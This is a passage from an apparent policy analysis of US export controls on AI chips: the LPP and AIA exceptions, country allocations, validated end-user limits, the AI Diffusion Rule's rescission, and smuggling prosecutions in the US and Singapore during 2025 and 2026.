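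One year's allowance was therefore small by the standards of January 2025, as BIS said. It could still become more useful, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. BIS acknowledged such advances when it compared published and unpublished models. But it set no schedule for adjusting LPP, whereas the ceilings for data-center companies rose over time. The allowance would have shrunk each year relative to a frontier cluster, even as it supported more capable models.

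### The older exception for low-value shipments

LPP closely resembles License Exception LVS ("shipments of limited value"), which BIS has had since at least 1996. LVS allows exporters to send small orders of many controlled goods to most countries without a license. Each type of goods has its own dollar limit per order, and a customer's purchases in a calendar year may not exceed twelve times that limit. In an example from *The LVS License Exception*, a guide by the law firm Tucker Arensberg, the limit is $5,000 per order, so a customer could receive up to $60,000 of those goods in a year.

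The Bureau of Industry and Security forbids exporters from splitting orders to fit under the LVS limit. If a customer wants $8,000 of equipment, the seller can't present the sale as two orders of $4,000. Neither side may adjust an order to make it qualify, although a seller may send a qualifying order in several shipments.

| | LVS | LPP |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars | TPP |
| Limit per order | Yes, for each type of goods | None |
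| Limit per year | Twelve times the order limit | 26.9 million TPP |
| Consignees counted | Ultimate or intermediate | Ultimate only |
| Splitting of orders | Expressly forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Certificate from the buyer | None in section 740.3 | Before shipment |

LPP had less need for a ban on splitting one customer's orders because it set no limit per order. Ten orders for 170 H100s would have used the same allowance as one order for 1,700. Splitting mattered only because shipments below 3.2 million TPP did not trigger the advance notice. A customer could have received its full allowance in nine such shipments, though BIS would still have received the certificates afterwards.

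The broader protections in LVS would have been more useful. LVS forbids using the exception to evade license requirements, which would cover a buyer who spreads one purchase across several companies. LPP has no such clause. The export regulations ban evasion in general, so BIS could still have acted against such a buyer, but a specific clause would have given sellers a clearer warning.

LVS also applies its yearly limit to intermediate consignees. If twelve supposed customers receive their goods through the same trading company, the total shipped through that company is also subject to the limit. Under LPP, each of the twelve would have kept its own allowance. Adding the LVS rule to LPP would have made it harder to get around the limit with shell companies that share a freight agent, but it would also have restricted ordinary freight companies that serve many unrelated customers.

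To keep exporters from using LVS to avoid the new limit, BIS withdrew it for 3A001.z, a category of chips that meet the AI chip thresholds but also fall under an older control. BIS explained that sellers might otherwise have exported these chips without the certificates, reports and volume limits of the new exceptions.

### Splitting a purchase among several companies

Twelve companies each using a full allowance could have bought 20,400 H100s in a calendar year, and 59 could have bought 100,300. Six companies could have bought 20,000 if each had used one year's allowance just before New Year and the next year's just after.

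Creating the shell companies would have added little to the cost, since 20,000 H100s would have cost about $750 million even at the lowest black-market price of 2024. The Information described an appliance company that bought 2,400 H100s through Malaysia. Under the limit, it would have needed two shell companies instead of one, and both would have had to buy directly from an exporter and sign certificates.

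The chance of discovery was a more serious obstacle. If investigators had a 5% chance of catching each company, independently of the others, the probability that all the companies escape would be 0.95 raised to the power of the number of companies. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher chance of detection. All three rates are invented for illustration.

| Companies | H100s in a year | All escape at 1% risk each | At 5% | At 20% |
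|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 20,400 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 59 | 100,300 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |

If each company had a 5% risk of being caught, a buyer using 59 companies would almost certainly lose at least one. But if investigators caught three and seized only their chips, the buyer would still have about 95% of what it ordered. To stop a large scheme, investigators would have to use the first discovery to find the other companies before most of the chips had left.

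The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Companies set up by the same people often share an address, a broker or a freight agent. A dozen new firms all ordering the same servers in amounts just below the limit would also look suspicious. If this raised each company's risk of being caught from 5% to 10%, the chance that all twelve escaped would fall from 54% to 28%.

The companies' risks of being caught could also be linked in a way that helps the buyer. Suppose there is an even chance that BIS never compares the certificates and so catches nobody, and that otherwise it has a 10% chance of catching each company. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance that all 59 escape is about 0.50, ten times as high as before, because the same gap in enforcement protects every company.

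Some buyers could have combined their allowances without deceiving anyone. Section 740.29 limited how many chips each owner could buy but not how many could be installed in one building, so twelve unrelated companies could have installed their chips side by side and rented them all to one developer. The LPP certificate contains no terms on renting out computing power. Buyers using the rule's separate exception for allied countries, however, had to agree not to rent chips to companies from outside the listed countries for training controlled models, unless BIS gave permission.

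BIS also did not limit how many companies in a country could use LPP. It planned a separate allocation for each country, but would count only licensed chips toward it. Thirty companies using LPP in full could together have imported as much in one year as the basic allocation allowed most countries over three years.

### Counting companies with the same owner

Section 740.29 defines the ultimate consignee as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips. An Indonesian group with five subsidiaries would have had one allowance. But in its explanation of the rule, BIS described the consignee as the entity that owns the chips. If each subsidiary owned its own servers, the group might have claimed five allowances, or 8,500 H100s a year. The text of a regulation normally takes precedence over the agency's explanation, so the stricter reading was probably correct.

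Even the stricter definition doesn't specify what share of a company a parent must own, so if two groups each owned half of a joint venture, neither would clearly be its ultimate parent. It is also uncertain whether BIS would have treated a person who directly owned twelve companies as a "parent entity". BIS was more precise in its exception for chip manufacturing, where its definition of a commercial firm includes parents, subsidiaries and other subsidiaries of the same parent.

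A precise definition helps mainly when the ownership records are accurate. Smugglers can register companies in the names of nominees, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf. Investigators may need bank transfers, emails or phone records to show that the companies have the same owner. A seller that deals with only one of the companies is unlikely to see this evidence.

BIS made one exception to counting chips by owner. A company based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners could count its chips toward the allowance of another company that would operate them. For example, an American firm might own servers in Kenya, Ghana and Peru, with a different local company running them in each country. It could count each set against the local operator's allowance, so its own allowance would not limit the whole business. This suited cloud and leasing companies, but it meant that BIS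 would sometimes have to track operators as well as owners.

### Who could see the running total

Only the customer knew what it had received from all exporters together. BIS would have had to reconstruct the total from several incomplete records.

The certificates would have shown which companies were using LPP and which exporters were supplying them. But the required wording includes only a general description of the goods, not the number of chips or their total TPP. Exporters had to give advance notice of large shipments, but the regulation doesn't specify what the notice should contain.

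Export declarations were a better source of quantities. The government created a code, C75, for declarations of shipments under LPP, so officials could have searched for those shipments. However, exporters file these declarations for goods leaving the United States, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't normally appear in them, even when US export rules apply to it. BIS could have missed many deliveries unless it asked the sellers for their records.

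The timing of the reports created another problem. Suppose a new customer orders 1,000 H100s from each of four exporters in the same week. It has not yet received any chips, so it can truthfully sign all four certificates. The four shipments then arrive together and put the customer well over the limit, but BIS may not receive the certificates until 30 days after the shipments left. Even the additional statement that BIS described in its explanation might not have prevented this, since no single order would exceed the limit. The customer's own notice that it had reached the limit would come only after the last permitted delivery.

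An exporter could also have broken the rules after collecting the certificate that BIS required, because any chips above the limit fell outside the exception and needed a license. The exporter would have had a strong defense against criminal charges, but BIS could still have imposed civil penalties. A central register in which BIS recorded each order before shipment would have solved most of this problem, but it would have made LPP slower and more like a license.

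BIS estimated that the entire AI Diffusion Rule would add only 800 submissions. If that was right, even a small staff could have checked the LPP certificates by hand for repeated addresses or signatures. But the estimate seems low for a rule that introduced a worldwide license requirement and a certificate for LPP shipments.

### What a buyer's signature was worth

A certificate is most useful with honest customers. A company that buys servers for several departments has to add up its purchases before signing, and it may find that it is close to the limit. An established business also has assets and a reputation to protect and may depend on American suppliers for years.

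A smuggler has much less to lose. The people behind the Malaysian shell company in the case The Information reported had already put effort into making it look genuine, and signing one more document would have been easy. If investigators later found the certificate was false, the company might no longer exist, and the signer might be in a country that would not extradite them.

A false certificate could still help prosecutors. It would contain a name, a date and a specific statement about the chips the company had received, so a defendant could not easily claim to have misunderstood the limit. It could also connect companies that seemed unrelated if, for instance, the same person had signed for several. This would mostly help after the chips had shipped. To prevent diversion, someone would have had to check the buyer before shipment, and section 740.29 did not require BIS to approve the buyer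 or visit its premises.

### Objections and replies

Much of the opposition was to the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. Morrison Foerster reports that executives in the chip and AI industries expected it to hold back development, while European Union officials feared that it would restrict their access to chips. The list of allied countries included only ten of the EU's 27 members. A Polish company in Warsaw would have needed a license to buy more than 1,700 H100s in a year, while a company in Berlin could have bought large quantities under the exception for allies. The rule drew 67 public comments, according to the Federal Register (2025).

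A limit of 1,700 chips a year could seriously constrain a commercial cloud company. Outside LPP, a larger buyer could apply for a license, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country's allocation ran out, or seek approved status as a data-center operator. Both routes took more work and time, and approval was not certain. The limit was generous for a university or a hospital, which might have had more trouble with the ban on distributors.

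The same limit looks loose for enforcement. Many of the deals that journalists uncovered in 2024 involved a few hundred chips or fewer, so a front company could have stayed far below the limit. The 60 H100 baseboards that a buyer allegedly obtained from Lenovo under a false American address held at most 480 chips. BIS could reply that the headquarters test and the bans on certain users still applied, and that a direct sale with a signed certificate left better evidence than a sale through a reseller. But a lower limit would not have stopped buyers from using false identities. With a limit of 500 H100s, a buyer who wanted 20,000 would have needed 40 companies instead of twelve. That would have made discovery more likely, but it would also have forced many more legitimate customers to apply for licenses.

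### How far anyone could have used it

Exporters had little opportunity to use LPP as BIS intended. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with the new license requirements until May 15. Until then, a buyer in Malaysia with no Chinese parent, for example, needed neither a license nor an exception. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

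Exporters had needed licenses for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 since 2023, however, so LPP could in principle have replaced some of those licenses from January. The filing system had a code for such shipments by January 29, but the conflict with section 740.2 would have made a cautious exporter hesitate. Export declarations with the code C75, together with the certificates sent to BIS, would show whether anyone used the exception.

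The rule's text remained in place after the decision not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS promised in May 2025 to formalize the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register. But in March 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, still listed section 740.29 among the current license exceptions.

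## January to May 2025: limits for countries and large data centers, and their withdrawal

License Exception LPP covered purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. For larger purchases, the AI Diffusion Rule offered several routes with different limits, and a buyer's choice among them depended mostly on where it was headquartered. BIS intended these limits to keep large stocks of chips out of countries where smugglers could reach them, and the training of the most advanced AI models in the United States and allied countries. BIS abandoned the limits on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply.

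### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted all countries into three groups, which lawyers and researchers usually call Tiers 1, 2 and 3. Tier 1, the allied group, consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS said it chose these partners because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its partners.

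The embargoed group was Country Group D:5 plus Macau. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 countries in D:5, including China, Russia and Iran but also Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon. BIS left its strict rules for this group unchanged.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which included Poland, India, Israel and Singapore. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a critique of US policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the group as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". Exporters had needed licenses for Saudi Arabia since 2023, but the requirement was new for Poland and Malaysia.

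### The exception for close allies

Companies in the allied group could buy any number of chips without a license, under License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization"). The buyer and its ultimate parent both had to be based in the group, so a Polish company's Berlin subsidiary did not qualify. Each buyer signed a one-time certificate, in which it promised not to pass the chips to a company from outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies to train models using more than 10^26 operations.

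The seller had to send this certificate to BIS before the first shipment if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS would have learned about the largest clusters in allied countries without collecting paperwork on ordinary sales. But one paragraph of the exception, preserved by AGORA, required sellers to submit every certificate, while another limited this duty to sales to the large buyers. Neither set a period over which to add up the TPP. A company could also have bought 10,000 H100s from each of three sellers, for a total of 30,000, without any one seller's sales reaching the threshold.

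A second rule, published on January 16, narrowed the exception. For some chips, it now applied only if BIS had approved or provisionally authorized the designer. The rule followed a case in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips that ended up with Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the case as evidence that Chinese firms were using shell companies and intermediary design firms to hide their involvement, and that diversion therefore began at the factory.

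### An allocation for each country

A middle-group buyer that wanted more than LPP allowed could apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until its licenses for that country reached a total of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. After that it would refuse. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward this limit, and Rhodium Group points out that chips below the 3A090.a thresholds, such as Nvidia's H20, did not either.

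BIS meant the allocations to limit the risk of diversion and to push large buyers toward a stricter approval program for data centers. The license requirement probably mattered more against smuggling than the size of the allocations. The appliance company that obtained 2,400 H100s through Malaysia in 2024 would have used less than 5% of the Malaysian allocation. But a single order of that size would have needed a license, so an official would have reviewed the shell company before the chips shipped.

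Every middle-group country had the same allocation, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff also noted in *The Parting Blow*. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could import as many licensed chips as Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000. The limit was therefore tight for a large economy and generous for a small trading hub.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes agreements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. No country had received an increase when BIS published the rule. Rhodium Group also notes that a middle-group country had no defined way to join the allied group, whatever agreements it signed.

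BIS described the allocation as a limit on the "installed base", which means that a country would regain capacity when chips broke down or left the country. Yet BIS planned to track use of the allocation by adding up the TPP on the licenses it issued, and the rule did not require ordinary license holders to report broken or relocated chips. Each application had to include a firm purchase order, and licenses would generally last one year, so a company could not easily reserve capacity it had no plans to use. A company that applied first could still use up the whole allocation, because BIS set no share aside for universities or hospitals.

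The text was also unclear about allied companies that built data centers in middle-group countries, such as a British company in Malaysia. One paragraph gave these companies a presumption of approval wherever they operated, but the next applied the allocation to all exports to middle-group countries.

### Universal operators: limits by share

Large cloud companies would have struggled to get a new license for each foreign site, so BIS adapted an older program for them. Under this program, the "validated end user" authorization, BIS vets a buyer once and then lets sellers supply it without further licenses. BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024 and split the data center authorization into universal and national versions in January 2025.

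Only companies from the allied group could become universal validated end users. They could build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. BIS set no ceiling on their total computing power, but it restricted where they could put it:

- at most 25% outside the allied group
- at most 7% in any one country outside the allied group
- for American companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

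These shares were meant to keep the largest clusters, and therefore frontier model training, in the United States or close allies. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

Those 70,000 chips would have exceeded the country's normal allocation, but they did not count toward it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Rhodium Group saw this as a way for middle-group countries to get around the limit by working with vetted cloud companies. The bureau probably wanted this, since the chips would then belong to an operator it had vetted.

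The shares favored companies that were already very large. A universal operator with 10,000 H100s could have put only 700 in any one middle-group country, fewer than a local company could have bought in a year under LPP. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Heim (2025) describes computing power as the means by which the United States hoped to shape the spread of AI, and expects the framework to strengthen providers from the allied group.

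### National operators: a rising ceiling

A company from the middle group could apply to become a national validated end user. It needed a separate authorization for each country, and BIS limited how much computing power it could have installed there. The limit was to rise from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits about a year behind the frontier so that no single foreign operator could gather enough chips in one country to compete with the leading developers.

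The ceiling did not limit the total number of chips in a country. Two approved companies in Malaysia could have had 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, and none of those would have counted toward Malaysia's allocation. One company with approvals in Malaysia and Indonesia could have owned just as many. Training a single model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, but BIS would have had to deny a company's applications to stop it from collecting authorizations.

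Foreign governments had some say in these approvals. One part of the rule made national status conditional on an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States, but another provided only that officials might seek assurances from that government before granting it.

### Security conditions

Both kinds of operator had to accept 19 paragraphs of conditions. They could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies. Outside assessors had to attest each year that the data centers met demanding US government security standards. Server halls could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, and to report thefts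 or losses in transit within 30 days.

The reporting duties were the requirements most directly relevant to smuggling. Twice a year, an operator had to tell BIS how many chips of each type it had at each facility, and account for any it had lost, moved or resold. An applicant for national status also had to list its customers and explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Such records would have given inspectors more reliable evidence than the serial-number labels that smugglers had copied in 2024.

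The conditions restricted remote access less. An operator could not train a model using more than 10^26 operations for a customer from outside the allied group. Perkins Coie estimated that this threshold was roughly twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. A Chinese company could therefore have rented chips to train a model as large as any existing one, unless another rule forbade it. It could also have rented chips to run finished models, which the conditions expressly allowed.

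### One buyer, three orders

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has never bought advanced AI chips and wants H100s for a new data center. How it can get them depends on the size of the order.

| Order | TPP | Share of Malaysia's basic allocation | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Not counted | License Exception LPP |
| 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 20% | License |
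| 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 200% | National validated end user |

To buy 1,000 chips, the company signs the LPP certificate and orders directly from an exporter. If the chips are sent in one shipment, the exporter notifies BIS beforehand, but nobody has to approve the sale.

The company needs a license for 10,000 H100s. BIS presumes approval if enough of the allocation is left. If other Malaysian buyers have already received licenses for 45,000 H100s, only 5,000 remain. The company might take another 1,700 under LPP, but it would still be 3,300 short and would have to wait or persuade its government to negotiate a higher allocation.

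An order for 100,000 chips is twice the basic allocation. Even if Malaysia had obtained the full increase, this one company would use the country's entire allocation. Its realistic choice is to become a national operator, meet the security conditions and install the chips in stages. The ceiling was about 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 and 80,000 in the third, and reached 100,000 only in the fourth.

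The company could also rent capacity from a universal operator. To place 100,000 H100s in Malaysia under the 7% limit, that operator would have needed more than 1.4 million in total, so only the largest cloud companies could have considered it.

### The dispute over the rule

Trade lawyers objected to the rule's complexity. Perkins Coie thought it contained "arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions" that BIS had ever issued. *The US AI Diffusion Rule*, from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, reports criticism of the rule's vague language, limited enforceability and possible harm to innovation. The contradictions over certificates, allied companies and government arrangements support the complaint about vagueness. BIS could answer that LPP or the allied exception covered most customers, so they would never have to deal with the difficult parts.

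Chip and cloud companies had commercial reasons to oppose the limits. A chip maker could lose sales whenever a country used up its allocation, and a cloud company might have to turn down a customer because its chips were in the wrong place. BIS anticipated one of their concerns and published figures for three years, which it said would make planning easier. But it published none for the years after 2027, and a data center opened that year would need new chips long afterwards.

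Countries outside the allied group cared about their status as well as the number of chips they could buy. The rule divided the European Union's single market, since a German company would have needed permission from the US government to sell its used servers to a Polish one. BIS did not explain how Poland or Switzerland had failed its two criteria. The White House argued that 50,000 chips were enough for foreign governments, healthcare and local businesses. That was plausible for most countries in early 2025, when few had clusters of that size, but the argument did not cover allies that wanted to develop large models themselves.

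CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that middle-group countries might treat dependence on the United States as a risk and gradually turn to other suppliers. The controls on AI models could add to this, because developers could avoid them by publishing their models openly, and Chinese companies were already prominent in open models. In early 2025, though, a country that turned away from Nvidia had few alternatives, since Huawei could not supply enough chips even for China.

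The best argument for a worldwide rule was that smuggling can move to countries without restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the Biden administration restricted sales to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If the United States restricted that region too, the trade might move to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A rule that covers every country at once avoids this problem, but it burdens many countries where nobody has found any smuggling. Carnegie thought that officials might return to something like the three groups if they eventually tired of restricting one region after another. The new version could then be simpler and stronger, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland.

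The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) took a similar position in a comment to BIS that April. It endorsed the rule's security aims, warned that even short pauses could "open the floodgates for chip stockpiling and smuggling," and asked BIS to design any revision around what the agency could enforce. Enforcement capacity was a serious limitation, because BIS would have had to track allocations for well over a hundred countries and inspect secure data centers on several continents, on top of its existing cases.

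### Non-enforcement and its legal consequences

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement, and on the same day it published guidance on how companies should guard against diversion.

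The announcement did not mention the argument that smuggling would move to unrestricted countries, or indicate what the replacement would contain. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, thought the administration might use new restrictions both against smuggling and as leverage in trade talks. Reports soon followed that officials were drafting controls for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*. These controls would have been a return to restricting one region at a time.

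Law firms described the rule's legal status in different ways. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* described a rescission that BIS had "initiated", while Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* described only an intent to rescind. Their caution was justified because an agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing another one, and a press release does not remove the text. The Federal Register's record of the rule shows only a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The formal repeal came with the new restrictions of November 2026 and covered most of the rule.

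In the meantime, a company that sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish buyer without a license was breaking the written rule, apparently with the agency's approval. Kessler's instruction was addressed to BIS's own staff. A later administration could have withdrawn it, and federal law generally allows five years to seek civil penalties. The practical risk was small, because a seller could point to the announcement and prosecutors would have had great difficulty proving a willful violation. Still, a bank or insurer financing a large data center might reasonably have wanted stronger assurance than a press release.

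Ignoring the January text entirely would have left the section with no license requirement for sending an H100 to Shanghai, because BIS had turned the older requirement for such chips into the worldwide one. The headquarters test for those chips had also become part of the new text. BIS clearly did not intend to drop these controls, and it continued to treat sales to China and to Chinese-owned companies abroad as restricted. Exporters therefore had to follow the controls as they stood before January 2025, although some of the wording was no longer in the regulations.

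## 2025: the first large criminal cases, and investigations in Asia

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and advised sellers on how to recognize customers who might divert chips. A company in Singapore or Malaysia with no visible Chinese parent could still buy any number of H100s without a license, so much depended on whether sellers noticed signs of diversion. By the end of the year the Justice Department had announced three large cases against people who allegedly sent Nvidia chips from the United States to China. Singapore charged three men over purchases of servers, and Malaysia began to require permits for sending US AI chips onward.

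### What BIS asked sellers to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags. Several describe a company that could have been made up recently, with little online presence, a virtual office, or no known location where the chips will be installed. Others describe a freight forwarder or other buyer with no obvious use for the chips, or a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS also told sellers to be wary if they couldn't find out where a customer's ultimate parent company was based.

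In a market growing this fast, most honest buyers raise one of two flags. The first applies to a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the second to one that did but has received significantly more since. A seller therefore learns little from either flag unless something else is also wrong.

BIS recommended seven checks, mainly for new customers. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. They should tell customers, including American ones, that the chips need a license for certain destinations, and get a signed statement of who will use them and for what. The data center should confirm in writing that the user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS called a site visit or an independent audit best practice.

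BIS called for extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power roughly 8,000 chips, not counting power for cooling. BIS was more concerned here about remote access than smuggling. It warned that supplying a cloud provider could require a license if the seller knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

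The guidance did not change the law, but a seller that ignored a published warning sign would find it harder to later deny "knowledge" of a violation. None of the 11 new flags concerns the source of a customer's money, although prosecutors pointed to payments from China in all three American cases that year.

### California: ALX Solutions

In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they used their company, ALX Solutions, to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a license between October 2022 and July 2025. They had founded the company shortly after the license requirement began.

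BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports from court documents that the shipments allegedly included H100s. Between August 2023 and July 2024, ALX bought more than 200 of these chips from the server maker Supermicro, allegedly declaring that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. Investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one of them in January 2024. Prosecutors also allege that in December 2024 ALX falsely labeled a shipment containing chips that required a license for export to China.

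An end-use check supplied some of the evidence. One invoice, for $28.4 million, named a customer in Singapore, but a US export control officer there could not find the company at its address, according to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*. At 2024 black-market prices, that sum would have paid for about 570 to 760 H100s, so the 200 chips from Supermicro were probably only part of the trade. Shortly before the arrests, agents searched the office of the defendants' company and seized the defendants' phones, where they found messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

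The charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in the same district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The court and the type of offense match the ALX case, but it is not certain that the defendant was Geng or Yang.

### Florida: a real estate company that bought supercomputers

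The defendants in the Florida case allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned it. Agents arrested them and two other men, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, in November 2025. Fortune (2025) identifies Raymond as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's processors, and prosecutors say his Alabama company supplied the chips.

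The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarizes the four exports described in the indictment. In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory and the same TPP.

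The route ran through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of lying about the destination, falsifying paperwork and writing fake contracts, and of receiving more than $3.89 million from China. Ho faces the most charges, including nine counts of money laundering. Prosecutors have not said publicly what first drew their attention to the group, but agents must have known of the scheme before the arrests, because they intercepted two of the shipments.

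BIS's guidance would have helped little against this arrangement. A seller who compared Janford's name with its orders should have become suspicious, but the alleged seller was part of the conspiracy. The firms that supplied Raymond were selling to an established distributor and had less reason to ask questions. Fortune reported that, in May 2026, the government was seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

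### Texas: Operation Gatekeeper

On December 8, 2025, prosecutors in Houston unsealed the largest of the three cases. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million came from China to finance the purchases.

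The number of chips that reached China is less clear. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reports that Hao Global sold $160 million worth to Chinese businesses, whereas the Justice Department's figure includes attempts. Epoch AI, also citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At 2024 black-market prices, $160 million would have bought 3,200 to 4,300 chips, so perhaps half never arrived. The Justice Department says the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

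Two other men face charges over related dealings with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company: Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors say the alleged scheme began by November 2023, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*.

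The complaint against Gong describes how a sale inside the United States could become an illegal export. Straw buyers, who buy goods for someone whose identity they hide, allegedly told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that did not require a license. The chips went to several American warehouses, where Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company called "SANDKYAN". The export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts.

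Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips for the logistics company and agreed to have them conceal that the goods were going to China. When federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly led discussions about a story that would get it released. The group therefore seems to have known of the government's interest before the arrests in November and December.

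Hsu faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge and five on the other. Covering Katy News reports that he agreed to cooperate in return for a possibly shorter sentence. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial, according to The Wire China.

Prosecutors announced the case the same day the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales to China. Defense lawyers may argue that chips the government is willing to let China buy can't be very dangerous. That argument could affect sentencing, but the policy change did not authorize earlier unlicensed exports.

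### Singapore: fraud against the server makers

Singapore charged Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming with fraud on February 27, 2025, before any of these American cases became public. At the time, US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third countries. Li allegedly lied to a supplier in 2023 by naming a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the user of the servers, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). Prosecutors later identified the supplier as Supermicro. ThePrint reported in March that they accused Woon and Wei of conspiring to defraud Dell and Supermicro in 2024.

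The fraud charges reflect the limits of Singapore's jurisdiction. US export rules are not Singaporean law, but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the servers reached China, which would be difficult because they went on to Malaysia. *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*, in The Standard, reports that Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

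Malay Mail (2025) reported that prosecutors asked for another eight weeks in June 2025 because the investigation was still at an early stage. By then it involved an estimated US$390 million. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that she conspired with Wei and Woon from November 2023 to February 2025 to deceive Dell about who would use the servers. Police had been investigating 22 people and companies.

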